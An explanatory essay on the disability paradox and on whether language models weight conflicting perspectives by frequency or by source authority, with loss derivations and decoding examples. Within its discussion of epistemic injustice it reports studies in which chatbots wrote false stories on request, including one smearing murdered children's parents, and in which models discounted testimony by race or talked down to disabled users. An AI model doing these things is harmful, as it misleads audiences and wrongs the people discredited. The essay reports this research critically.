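# Whether language models weight conflicting perspectives by frequency or by source authority

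## The disability paradox and the imbalance between insiders and outsiders in text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text after training on a very large collection of existing writing. Writers often contradict one another, and when they do, the model's answers could follow the most common view, the view of the sources with the highest standing, or the view of the people with first-hand knowledge. The choice matters when one group lives a certain kind of life and other people do most of the writing about it. Disability is a useful subject for studying this problem because researchers have measured how far the two groups disagree.

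Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, asked why many people with serious and persistent disabilities report a good or excellent quality of life when most outside observers think their daily existence undesirable. The term "disability paradox" now refers to this mismatch in general. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, and nearly half did not. They attributed both the good and the poor reports to whether the person had found a balance between body, mind and spirit and had kept up harmonious relationships with the people around them and their surroundings.

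*Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports that 82.4% of the 714 practising US physicians surveyed said people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than people without. That figure combines "a little worse" and "a lot worse", and physicians who chose the milder answer may have been right about the average. Most disabled people report good lives, far better than non-disabled people estimate. But Avram Hiller's 2023 literature review, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), found that in most studies disabled people rate their own lives somewhat lower than non-disabled people rate theirs, and much lower for certain disabilities. Some writers, such as Stahl (2025) in *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care*, say that disabled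 people rate their quality of life about the same as everyone else. Hiller's review is the better guide because it checks that claim against the studies scholars cite for it. The paradox is the gap between what insiders report and what outsiders expect, and it does not require the two groups to be equally happy.

*Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994) shows most clearly how wide the gap can be. Researchers surveyed emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three level I trauma centres, which treat the most severe injuries, and compared the 153 completed questionnaires with ratings that 128 survivors of high-level spinal cord injuries had given earlier. Only 18% of the staff imagined they would be glad to be alive with a severe spinal cord injury, whereas 92% of the survivors said they were glad to be alive. Similarly, 17% of the staff expected their quality of life to be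 average or better, while 86% of the survivors rated theirs that way. Twenty-eight percent of the staff thought a patient's future quality of life should help decide which interventions to provide, and 22% would want nothing done to ensure their own survival after such an injury.

The comparison is between one group's guess and another group's report, and the second group includes only survivors. It is hard to see how that could account for a difference of 74 percentage points.

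*Surrogate Wars* (Fiester, 2024) misattributes the 18% and 92% figures to Iezzoni and colleagues, who asked about significant disability in general, not spinal cord injury. The numbers match the 1994 survey exactly. A reader of Fiester's article would mistake a thirty-year-old result from three trauma centres, where many of the respondents were nurses and technicians, for a recent national finding about physicians. A model trained on both articles would have one finding under two attributions, which shows on a small scale how a claim can gain copies and prestige without new evidence.

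Some people with very severe conditions also report a good life. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate only with their eyes. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed a French group for six years. Of the 30 people who rated their quality of life at both the start and the end, 21 reported that it had held steady or improved. However, the researchers had originally written to 197 people, and how most of them would have answered is unknown. The study therefore shows that a satisfactory life with the syndrome is possible and can last, but not how common it is.

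People with little disability can also rate their health poorly. For *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* (2021), Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues interviewed eight stroke survivors who called their health good or excellent despite significant disability, and seven who called it fair or poor although they had little disability left. Clinically measured severity is a weak guide to how people will describe their health, and insiders' accounts are not all positive.

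### Why expectations and reports differ

Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, summarizes the usual explanations. A healthy person who imagines a disability thinks mainly about what it would change and forgets how much of life would carry on as before. Psychologists call this the focusing illusion. Healthy people also tend not to foresee that they could adapt as disabled people do, by finding new ways to do ordinary tasks, shifting their goals and discovering new sources of meaning.

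Patients and healthy people may see the illness in the same way but use the rating scale differently, which would explain away much of the paradox. A patient's "70 out of 100" may mean "70, for someone in my situation". People do recalibrate like this in some surveys, for instance by judging their health against that of others their own age.

*Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) tested whether patients rate their own illness higher only because they use the rating scale differently. The researchers asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions and circumstances, including the two diseases, from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). If patients simply gave higher numbers, all their ratings would rise together and their own disease would keep its place in the ranking. Instead, patients ranked their own illness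 higher than the healthy group did, and the groups used the scale in much the same way across the full set of conditions. For lung disease, the difference in ratings was slight, but the difference in rank was clearer. The participants were volunteers from an internet panel, and the result may not hold for every condition, such as paralysis or blindness, but it is still good evidence that scale use does not explain the whole gap.

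The same data also illustrate that a speaker is an insider only in relation to a particular condition. Quadriplegia received an average rating of 15.5, the lowest on the list and below the death of a child in a car accident. That average includes the patients' ratings, but people with diabetes had first-hand knowledge of diabetes and were mostly as much outsiders on paralysis as anyone else. Being an insider does not establish whether a speaker is right, and philosophers dispute how far people can be mistaken about their own well-being.

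### Who writes about disability

In the written record, insider testimony is what people say about their own condition or way of life, and outsider commentary is what everyone else says about it, including professionals and institutions.

Iezzoni and colleagues estimate that more than sixty-one million people in the United States are disabled. But the people with any one condition are few compared with the clinicians, relatives, journalists, charities, insurers and novelists who may write about it. The professions whose writing carries the most weight also have few disabled members. In *Workplace Accommodations and Attrition Among Physicians With Disabilities* (2026), 154 of 5,917 physicians, or 2.6%, reported a disability, and a further 2.8% did not disclose whether they had one. This is at best a rough proxy for how much text about a condition comes from people who have it, because it counts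 physicians rather than pages, and a physician who is deaf has no first-hand knowledge of spinal cord injury.

Some official documents contain outsiders' estimates by design. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life multiplied by a score for the state of health. *Perceptions of the impact of disability and impairment on health* (2019) explains that NICE requires representative samples of the general population to value those health states, on the ground that public money should follow the public's priorities. This may be a fair way to spend taxes, but it means that the value an official appraisal gives a disabling condition comes mostly from people who have had to imagine living with it.

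Medical teaching may pass on the same expectations. In a 2019 report that Stahl quotes, the National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, said that healthcare providers significantly undervalue life with a disability. It partly blamed medical education, most of which lacks accurate information about how disabled people live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, until recently philosophers more often assumed than defended the view that disability is bad for people. Such an assumption turns up in passing in stories and news reports that are not about quality of life, so it can take up far more text than any explicit argument.

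Some insiders also face obstacles to writing. In 2007, 77% of the people in Rousseau and colleagues' sample communicated mainly through a board and a yes-no code. Mavaddat and colleagues had to exclude stroke survivors with severe aphasia (loss of language) or marked cognitive deficits. When insiders do speak, their words are often published in documents written by others. The 153 people Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed appear in the literature as a percentage and some analysis in the two researchers' article. Counting documents by author would class that article as outsider text, although its central claim came from disabled people.

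There are reasons to doubt the imbalance. Disabled people have produced a great deal of testimony over the past fifty years. Based on that testimony and the research, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as beyond serious dispute that a great many of them lead rich and rewarding lives. Blogs and forums hold more testimony, and developers collect training text from the open web. For a condition with a busy online community, insiders may well write more than their doctors do. None of the works discussed so far measures what share of any training corpus disabled people wrote, and measuring it would be difficult because most pages do not reveal whether the author is disabled. The claim that outsiders have written most of the text is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, from who holds the relevant jobs and runs the relevant institutions.

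### How a language model acquires and uses text

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, it receives passages from the corpus and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then checks the probability of the token that did come next and computes a penalty, the loss. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, … the loss is

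L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the model's probability for each token given all the tokens before it. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty for that token is about 0.7; if it gave the token one chance in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. After each batch of text, the procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so as to make the penalty smaller.

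This formula has no term for truth, expertise or experience. A sentence by a trauma surgeon enters the sum in the same way as one by a wheelchair user, and a sentence that occurs a thousand times enters it a thousand times. The writer's identity can still matter indirectly. A passage that begins "In my years on the ward" tends to continue differently from one that begins "Since my accident", and a model that learns this difference will predict both more accurately.

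Developers then train the model further on a much smaller and more selective body of material, a stage called fine-tuning. This material may include example conversations, or ratings of the model's answers by people or other models. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and it can also change which views the assistant expresses. A developer could teach a model to speak respectfully and hopefully about disability without changing the original corpus, so an assistant's answers are imperfect evidence of what its pretraining text contained.

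After training, users give the model a prompt containing a question and sometimes instructions and documents. The prompt affects the answer but doesn't change the model's parameters. An answer can therefore draw on both the prompt and what the model learned in training, and the two may disagree. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between these two sources, within the prompt, or within the training data.

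### What "weight" could mean, and where to look for it

A model could give a claim weight, meaning let it count towards the answer, because the claim is frequent, because its source has authority, or because the speaker has first-hand knowledge. Source authority is the credibility a speaker has through institutional standing, credentials or reputation. People often use words like "reliable" or "expert" for both authority and first-hand knowledge, and for disability that is a mistake. The emergency doctors in the 1994 survey had authority on spinal cord injury but, so far as anyone knows, no experience of living with one, while the survivors had that experience whether or not they had credentials.

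Institutional standing and first-hand knowledge do not always favour opposite sides. William Peace, whom Fiester quotes, had both, as an anthropologist who had been paralysed since his youth. He wrote about a hospital clinician who reminded him, during a serious infection, that he was free to refuse life-saving antibiotics. The National Council on Disability, an official body, sides with the insiders against the medical profession. Some people also fall between insider and outsider. Among the physicians whom Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed, 36.2% said that they or a family member had a significant disability. A mother who has cared for a disabled son for twenty years knows a great deal about his life, but what she writes about it is still outsider commentary, because the condition is not hers.

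A model's answers about disability are therefore hard to interpret. If outsiders have written most of the text about spinal cord injury and also hold most of the credentials, a model would describe life after the injury as bleak whether it followed frequency or authority. A hopeful description could come from insider testimony, from recent official guidance that agrees with the insiders, or from fine-tuning that rewards an encouraging tone. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change one factor while holding the others constant, for example by keeping the number of documents fixed and changing only who appears to have written them.

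The result can also depend on how the experimenter asks the question. The simplest test is to ask about life after a spinal cord injury without naming a speaker, which shows the model's default answer. The experimenter can also name a speaker, either by asking how a person with such an injury would describe their life or by attributing a claim to a trauma surgeon and asking whether it is true. A model might give a gloomy default answer and yet report accurately, when asked, that most survivors are glad to be alive. Such a model has learned the insiders' view and associated it with insiders, but does not give that view to an ordinary user by default.

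The remaining option is to put conflicting accounts in the prompt, such as a clinician's forecast and a patient's memoir, and see which one the model follows. The experimenter controls the wording, the labels and the number of copies, so the causes are easier to isolate. But this tests how the model handles text in its prompt, and a model that follows the memoir there may revert to the clinician's forecast once the memoir is removed.

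## How much weight insider testimony deserves

Outsiders probably outnumber insiders for most conditions, so weighting perspectives by frequency would give outsiders nearly all the influence. Insiders deserve more weight than that because they have lived with the condition, and because outsiders tend to err in the same direction.

Koch (2005), in *Quality of Life and the Problem with QALY Researchers*, argues that even a moderately good guess about life with a condition requires some first-hand knowledge of it. Most people lack this knowledge, and Koch compares them to a dating teenager trying to picture a successful twenty-year marriage. How much weight first-hand knowledge deserves depends partly on what well-being is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if well-being consists of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, people are usually well placed to report on their own.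 If it consists of getting what one wants, they are somewhat less reliable, because they can misjudge what they want and whether they have it.

Firsthand experience alone would not justify overruling a majority of 99 to 1. If some outsiders guessed too high and others too low, averaging would remove most of the error, and a thousand rough guesses could be more accurate than ten good reports. But outsiders often make the same mistake, and asking more of them does not correct it. The focusing illusion is one reason. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) gives another: people who read a description of a health state, such as blindness, may respond to the shock of going blind rather than to years of being blind.

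### A thousand outsiders are not a thousand independent witnesses

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that sources with related errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 990 outsiders and 10 insiders each estimate the average quality of life with some condition on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person makes an individual error with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 15 points. These individual errors are independent, so they mostly cancel in a large group. Each group also has a shared error, identical for all its members, which does not cancel however many people join. If the shared error has standard deviation s and the group has n members, the variance of the group's average is

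V = s² + 15²/n.

Suppose also that every answer was equally plausible beforehand (a flat prior), that the errors follow a normal distribution, and that the two groups' shared errors are unrelated. The best estimate then weights each group's average by 1/V, a method called inverse-variance weighting. The insiders' share of the weight is

w = V(outsiders) / [V(insiders) + V(outsiders)].

If the shared error has a standard deviation of 20 for outsiders and 5 for insiders, the variances of the two groups' averages are 400 + 225/990 = 400.2 and 25 + 225/10 = 47.5. The ten insiders then get 400.2/447.7, or about 89%, of the weight.

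| Outsiders' shared error (SD) | Insiders' shared error (SD) | Insiders' weight | Estimate if outsiders average 40 and insiders 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 89% | 71 |
| 20 | 20 | 49% | 57 |
| 20 | 30 | 30% | 51 |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 40 |

The insiders' weight falls to 1%, their share of the head count, only when neither group has a shared error. If the outsiders have a shared error of 20, doubling their number would reduce the variance of their average only from 400.2 to 400.1. A single insider from the first row, with a variance of 250, would outweigh all 990 outsiders.

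The result depends on these shared errors, which nobody has measured for any real condition. It also depends on the two groups' errors being separate. If one prejudice affected all thousand people equally, it would not affect the comparison between the groups, so the right weight for the insiders would return to 1%, and the estimate would typically be about 20 points off whichever group one trusted. The argument therefore holds only if outsiders make a mistake that insiders do not, and the focusing illusion is a good candidate.

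Researchers who knew the size and direction of the outsiders' error could subtract it and use all 990 guesses. But they would have to measure that error by comparing the guesses with insiders' reports, so they would still be using insider testimony as the benchmark.

### How insiders could be wrong together

The best-known reason for doubting insiders is that they may have adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are limited. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated the idea with Aesop's fox, which cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Disabled people who call their lives good might likewise have stopped wanting what they cannot have.

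The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two versions of this worry. Elster objects to a preference that formed without reflection because an option was unavailable. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that the person has settled for something worse. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher of disability, replies that Nussbaum's version assumes what is in dispute. A critic who says that a contented wheelchair user has settled for less needs evidence that does not depend on the belief that disability is bad. This reply works against Nussbaum's version but not Elster's. The encyclopedia's response to Elster's version is that any test for distorted preferences should also apply to people who emigrate, marry or have children, since they too adjust their wants to new circumstances.

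Not all kinds of adaptation cast doubt on testimony. Someone who learns to walk with a stick has gained something on any view of well-being. Someone who has stopped noticing a discomfort is better off if well-being depends only on how life feels, but perhaps not if it also includes achievement or knowledge, which may be good for people whether or not they want them. Brazier and colleagues also mention less welcome kinds of adaptation, such as denial and lowered expectations.

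The worry is therefore greater when someone says only "I am happy" than when they describe what they do each day. The encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and could swallow only puréed food. Panzarino described running a private therapy practice, owning a home and a van, making art by mouth, and taking a blender out to dinner with friends. An outsider could check most of this without relying on how Panzarino felt about it.

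In the example, adaptation would be a shared error among the insiders. The second row of the table applies if this error is as large as the outsiders' error, and the third row applies if it is 1.5 times as large. If the outsiders' error stayed at 20, the insiders' shared error would need a standard deviation of 199 points on a 100-point scale to reduce their weight to their share of the head count. The objection can justify giving the insiders much less weight, but not ignoring them.

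People may also change the standards they judge themselves by, though differences in how people use rating scales do not seem to explain the whole paradox. Brazier and colleagues cite a patient with a spinal cord injury who took a question about walking to mean "wheeling", so a form would record little trouble with walking. When researchers ask patients to compare their own state with full health, someone who has had a lung disease for decades may find full health as hard to imagine as a healthy person finds the disease.

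Selection is harder to deal with, because insiders who write or answer surveys may differ from those who do not. Brazier and colleagues warn that people in poor health may be unable or unwilling to complete valuation surveys, and that those worst affected by a condition may be the least willing. In a Swedish survey of about 46,000 people who valued their own health, only 0.1% reported the worst level of mobility. Written testimony could be skewed in either direction, since a memoir may come from someone unusually resilient and a forum post from someone having an unusually bad week. Some disabled people may also overstate how well they are doing because they expect others to discount what they say. More testimony from the same kinds of writer would not correct these biases. The remedy is to look for insiders who seldom write, for example by interviewing people who cannot fill in a form alone.

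Outsiders also draw on a biased sample. An emergency doctor, for example, meets people in the first hours after an injury and may never see how they live ten years later.

### When insiders disagree

Some disabled people say that their disability has improved their lives, and others say it has made their lives worse. If this variation were only noise, it would matter little in the example, because doubling the individual error to 30 points would lower the insiders' weight from 89% to 78%. But they may all be right about their own lives, in which case a single average leaves out much of what a reader would want to know. A condition that harms everyone a little can have the same average effect as one that leaves 98% of people unharmed and ruins the lives of the rest.

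In *A Matter of Taste?*, Pols and Limburg (2015) found such differences among people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the body and kills half of patients within three years. They interviewed 11 patients in the Netherlands who were expecting or already using a feeding tube, and drew on a colleague's material about 28 more. Some patients refused a tube because they felt it disfigured the body, while others did not care how it looked. The same patient could also see the tube at first as a sign of decline and later, as the disease progressed, as a relief from the work of eating. A patient who dreads a tube knows ALS first-hand but has not yet lived with a tube, so it matters when testimony was written as well as who wrote it.

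Philosophers have tried to draw general conclusions about disability from this variation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnes holds that a physical disability is a "mere difference", which does not by itself make a person better or worse off. It may be good, bad or indifferent for someone depending on what accompanies it. Barnes sets aside the harm done by ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people and the barriers society creates for them. Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo similarly argue that most disabilities are neutral in themselves but are "high-impact traits", which, like religion, influence so much of a life that their effects differ widely from person to person. On this view, most disabled people could still be somewhat worse off, but Campbell and Stramondo dispute how much would follow from that.

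Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that most people think it wrong to cause a disability in someone else, which would be odd if disability were neutral. Barnes answers that causing one interferes with a person without consent, risks a result the person may never like, and forces them to adjust to a new life. Kahane and Savulescu reply that the act still seems wrong in imagined cases without these features. Barnes suspects that this remaining intuition comes from a prior belief that disability is bad.

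Jeff McMahan objects that a person with every disability at once would plainly be badly off, and not only because of discrimination, so each disability must contribute some harm. Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman's work suggests an answer. People can reach goods such as beauty or friendship by many routes, so losing one route may do no harm even though losing them all would be a disaster.

Testimony cannot settle these disputes, because they are about lives that nobody has led. Campbell and Stramondo stress how hard it is to know how a disabled person would have fared in a society without ableism. A person born deaf has never lived as a hearing person, and someone paralysed at thirty has lived both with and without paralysis, but not at the same age. The weight given to insiders should therefore vary with the subject. Their advantage is greatest on how their lives are going and smaller on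 whether they would have been better off without the disability. On survival rates after an injury, a clinician with good records may know more than any individual patient.

### Why health agencies ask the public

Many health agencies, including Britain's NICE, take their values for health states from the public rather than from patients. They commonly measure quality of life with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Patients report how much trouble they have in each area, and a formula called a value set converts their answers into a score on a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death.

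To build the value set, researchers describe a health state to members of the public and ask, for example, how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. If the answer is six, the state is worth 0.6. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* (Mitchell, Al-Janabi and colleagues, 2015) used British values in which the worst state scored −0.594, meaning the public judged it worse than being dead.

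One argument is that public money should follow the public's priorities. An American expert panel gave another in 1996, that people with no stake in a particular illness can judge more fairly between illnesses. Mitchell and colleagues also note that using one set of values for everybody lets an agency compare treatments for very different diseases. If patients rate themselves against others with the same disease, their ratings may not be comparable across diseases. Patients who have adapted well might also report so little loss that an agency would overlook serious limits on what they can do.

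However, people can pay for a health service without knowing what paralysis is like. Brazier and colleagues say that the public may want a part in health-care decisions without wanting to value health states, and that even if the public's values should count, relatively uninformed values may not be the best ones to use. Patients and the public also differ on which health problems matter most. In several large surveys in which people valued their own health, anxiety and depression had the greatest effect, whereas people valuing imagined states tended to emphasize pain and self-care. Giving insiders more weight would therefore not make every condition look milder, and could make depression look worse.

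Agencies differ on whose values to use. Swedish guidelines prefer values from people in the health state. As of 2017, Australia, Canada and Scotland preferred the public's values but accepted patients' values.

Patients do not always gain when an agency scores their lives more highly. If an agency values a year with a condition at 0.5, a complete cure adds 0.5 per year, but if it values that year at 0.8, the cure adds only 0.2. A drug that extends life without curing the condition becomes more valuable, because each extra year counts for 0.8. In its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), NICE proposed replacing a value set from the early 1990s with a new one, also based on the public's views, and had researchers test the change on 39 past decisions. The cost per quality-adjusted life year fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs, but rose by a median of 59% for non-cancer drugs that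 improved quality of life without extending it. NICE acknowledged that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. Patients' own values are usually higher than the public's and could have a similar effect, so a disabled person might say "my life is good" and still, without contradiction, want an agency to use the public's figures.

Brazier and colleagues favour a compromise in which the public still provides the values but first learns what the health states are like. In one study, members of the public valued rheumatoid arthritis health states more highly after listening to recordings of patients who described how they had adapted to the disease. In another, an exercise in thinking about adaptation raised the public's values for paraplegia. By contrast, a panel of 15 members of the public who valued 41 states repeatedly over six months did not significantly change their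 values after discussing them with one another. The panel was small, but the shared-error example would predict this result, because outsiders who talk only among themselves have no new information to correct a shared mistake. Brazier and colleagues caution that a shift towards patients' values does not prove that people are better informed.

An official score for paraplegia can have high source authority but contain very little first-hand knowledge, so readers should not take it as a finding about how people with paraplegia experience their lives.

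### Testimonial injustice

In 2007, the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which a listener gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) quotes Fricker's description of it as a wrong done to someone "specifically in their capacity as a knower".

A listener who doubts a memoir because its author has changed the story three times is not acting from prejudice. Neither is a statistician who gives less weight to all self-reports, whether or not the people making them are disabled, on good evidence that people overrate their own lives. But treating disabled people's self-reports as especially unreliable is a clear case of epistemic injustice, the wider category, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Fricker's principle requires listeners to give insiders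 the credibility that the evidence supports, not to believe everything they say.

In *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) define a credibility deficit as the speaker's reliability minus the credibility the listener assigns. If a speaker is right 80% of the time and a listener treats them as right 60% of the time, the deficit is 0.2. The measure works for software as well as people, but it leaves out the cause of the deficit, which Fricker uses to determine whether the deficit is an injustice.

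In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) argue that language models can amplify testimonial injustice. The models learn from text in which some groups are over-represented and others discredited, reproduce the dominant account, and present it to a huge audience that may trust the machine more than the people it describes. The argument fits the disability paradox well, but their evidence is less direct. In tests from 2023, ChatGPT wrote false stories for 80 of 100 prompts using one model and for all 100 using its successor, including a claim that the parents of murdered schoolchildren were actors. Because the prompts asked for false stories, the tests show that the models would help discredit witnesses on request, but not whose testimony they would favor by default.

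Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) also draw on Fricker in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, but they study how models answer disabled users. They put 500 technical questions to five models, with and without a statement such as "I am blind and use a screen reader". In one case, adding the statement changed an explanation of the Higgs boson from equations to metaphors. Their main index counts losses of technical content but not gains, so two answers to the same question could produce a positive score even if neither prompt included a disclosure. The firmer evidence is that disclosure lowered the answers by 0.86 of a school grade on a standard readability measure, which can move in either direction, and that human raters preferred the answers given without it. The study shows condescension towards disabled people when models explain things to them, but it does not show whether a model would believe their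 testimony.

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, directly tested how much models rely on a person's report, though they used labels for race, gender and status, not disability. A model had to work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from, using a report from another participant who was truthful 80% of the time. The model was not given that figure and had to estimate the participant's reliability. Only the description of the participant changed. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort, treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions when the participant was Black and in 9% when the participant was white. When it did assess the reports, it rated Black participants as slightly more reliable. Over all sessions, its estimates of reliability were 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants,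 when the true figure was 0.80 for both. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, and a larger OpenAI model discarded white participants' reports somewhat more often than Black participants' reports.

Arnold and colleagues attribute the gap to training meant to prevent discrimination, since the models often justified setting a report aside by saying that they did not take race into account. This is an inference, because the researchers did not vary the training. If they are right, a speaker can suffer Fricker's credibility deficit without the prejudice she thought caused it. Telling a model to ignore the description made matters worse, because it then discarded between 63% and 93% of reports from every group. It helped to run twelve rounds and tell the models after each one whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants had fallen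 below 0.02 in four of the five configurations. Such feedback is hard to give about quality of life, where the closest thing to a correct answer is usually the testimony whose reliability is in question.

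## What next-word training does with contradictory claims

Pretraining penalizes a model for each token it predicts badly and includes no instructions for handling disagreements between writers. The penalty is lowest when the model gives each competing claim a probability equal to the claim's share of the training text, a pattern known as frequency matching.

### Why frequency matching gives the lowest loss

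Suppose the words "After a spinal cord injury, quality of life is usually" occur many times in a corpus. The next word is "poor" in a fraction f of these passages and "good" in the rest. If the model gives "poor" a probability of p, its average loss on that word is

L(p) = −f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is −f/p + (1 − f)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = f, where the loss is lowest. If 90% of the passages continue with "poor", a model that gives "poor" a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.33. Raising the probability to 99% would increase the loss to 0.47, because the loss on each passage that continues with "good" would be much larger. Lowering it to 50% would increase the loss to 0.69.

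The same holds for any number of continuations. If q is the distribution of continuations in the text and p is the model's, the average loss is H(q) + D(q‖p). The first term is the unpredictability of the text, which the model cannot change. The second measures how far p is from q, and it is zero only when they are identical.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, apply this to text by several authors. If all the authors write equally often in every context, the ideal model's probabilities are the plain average of the authors' own. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, let some authors write more than others in a given context, so the average becomes a weighted one:

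p(y | c) = Σₛ P(s | c) · P(y | s, c).

Here c is the context, y is the continuation and s is a kind of speaker. The model weights each kind of speaker by how likely they are to be writing in that context. Truth, credentials and first-hand knowledge affect this weight only by giving evidence about who is writing.

The derivation describes an ideal model with unlimited data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why real models should come fairly close to that ideal in their calibration. If a model were systematically overconfident, scaling down its higher probabilities would reduce the loss, so training would tend to make that change. After pretraining, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Calibration is weaker than frequency matching, because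 it concerns averages over many questions and not the exact split on any one of them.

### A corpus of a thousand documents

An invented corpus shows what frequency matching does to a small group of insiders. Of 1,000 documents about life with some condition, outsiders wrote 990 and insiders wrote 10. Ninety percent of the outsiders call the quality of life "poor" and the rest call it "good". Among the insiders, 90% say "good". If the context gives no clue about the speaker, the ideal model's probability of "good" is

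0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.108, or 10.8%.

Insiders wrote only nine of the 108 documents that say "good", and outsiders who agree with them wrote the rest. Deleting all the insider documents would lower the probability of "good" from 10.8% to 10%.

If the context makes clear that the speaker is an insider, the probability rises to 90%. A partial clue has less effect than one might expect. Suppose 80% of the insiders' documents and 1% of the outsiders' contain a certain phrase. Then about eight insiders and ten outsiders have used it, so a writer who uses it is still slightly more likely to be an outsider.

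| What the context shows | Chance that the speaker is an insider | Probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is certainly an outsider | 0% | 10% |
| Nothing about the speaker | 1% | 10.8% |
| A phrase 80 times as common among insiders | 45% | 46% |
| Speaker is certainly an insider | 100% | 90% |

A question may favor one perspective even if it names no speaker. A formal question about "quality of life outcomes" resembles medical writing more than a memoir, so it could lower the weight the model gives the insiders' claims below 1%.

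Learning to tell the groups apart also reduces a model's loss only slightly when one group is tiny. The average loss on the word "good" or "poor" would be 0.469 bits (the unit of loss with base-2 logarithms) if the model always identified the speaker and 0.494 bits if it ignored the speaker, a difference of only 0.025 bits per document. With 500 documents from each group, the difference would be 0.53 bits, about 21 times as much. In practice, identifying the speaker also helps to predict vocabulary, tone and subject matter, so the total reduction in loss is larger than the reduction on this one word.

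In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) derived a similar saving for artificial text in which each passage was either entirely true or filled with random answers. The saving is greatest when the two kinds of passage are equally common. When 99% of passages were true, small models memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training but began to distinguish true passages from false ones only after about 7,500. The "true" answer in this experiment was the one the training text gave most often for a subject, so the models had learned to recognise passages that departed from the majority.

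Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta. The correct ending of a sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences in the prompt than after two true ones. A real model therefore adjusts its predictions to the kind of text it seems to be continuing. Training can also make a model absorb more from some sources than from others, an effect the thousand-document calculation leaves out.

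### How choosing the likeliest word removes the minority

A model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate procedure turns these probabilities into text. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes the common methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. Temperature sampling raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, then rescales the results and draws a token at random. The probabilities stay the same at τ = 1, and lower temperatures favour the most likely token.

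In the thousand-document example, a user who asked the question many times at temperature 1 would get "good" in 10.8% of answers. The share falls to 1.4% at temperature 0.5 and to zero with greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. If that threshold were 85%, "poor" would reach it alone and "good" would never be chosen.

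Developers have good reason to cut off unlikely tokens. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that errors accumulate as a model writes a longer text, and that cutting off these tokens improves quality but reduces diversity. Larger models accumulate errors at about the same rate as smaller ones, so better models still need this method.

Favouring the most likely token can also make a model more accurate than the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and at a temperature close to zero it played at a rating of about 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often better than a typical player's move. Abreu and colleagues found the same effect with invented facts. When each of 100 simulated writers was right about only 20%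 of the facts and their errors were independent, greedy decoding gave the correct answer more than 80% of the time. At temperature 1, the model was about as accurate as the writers.

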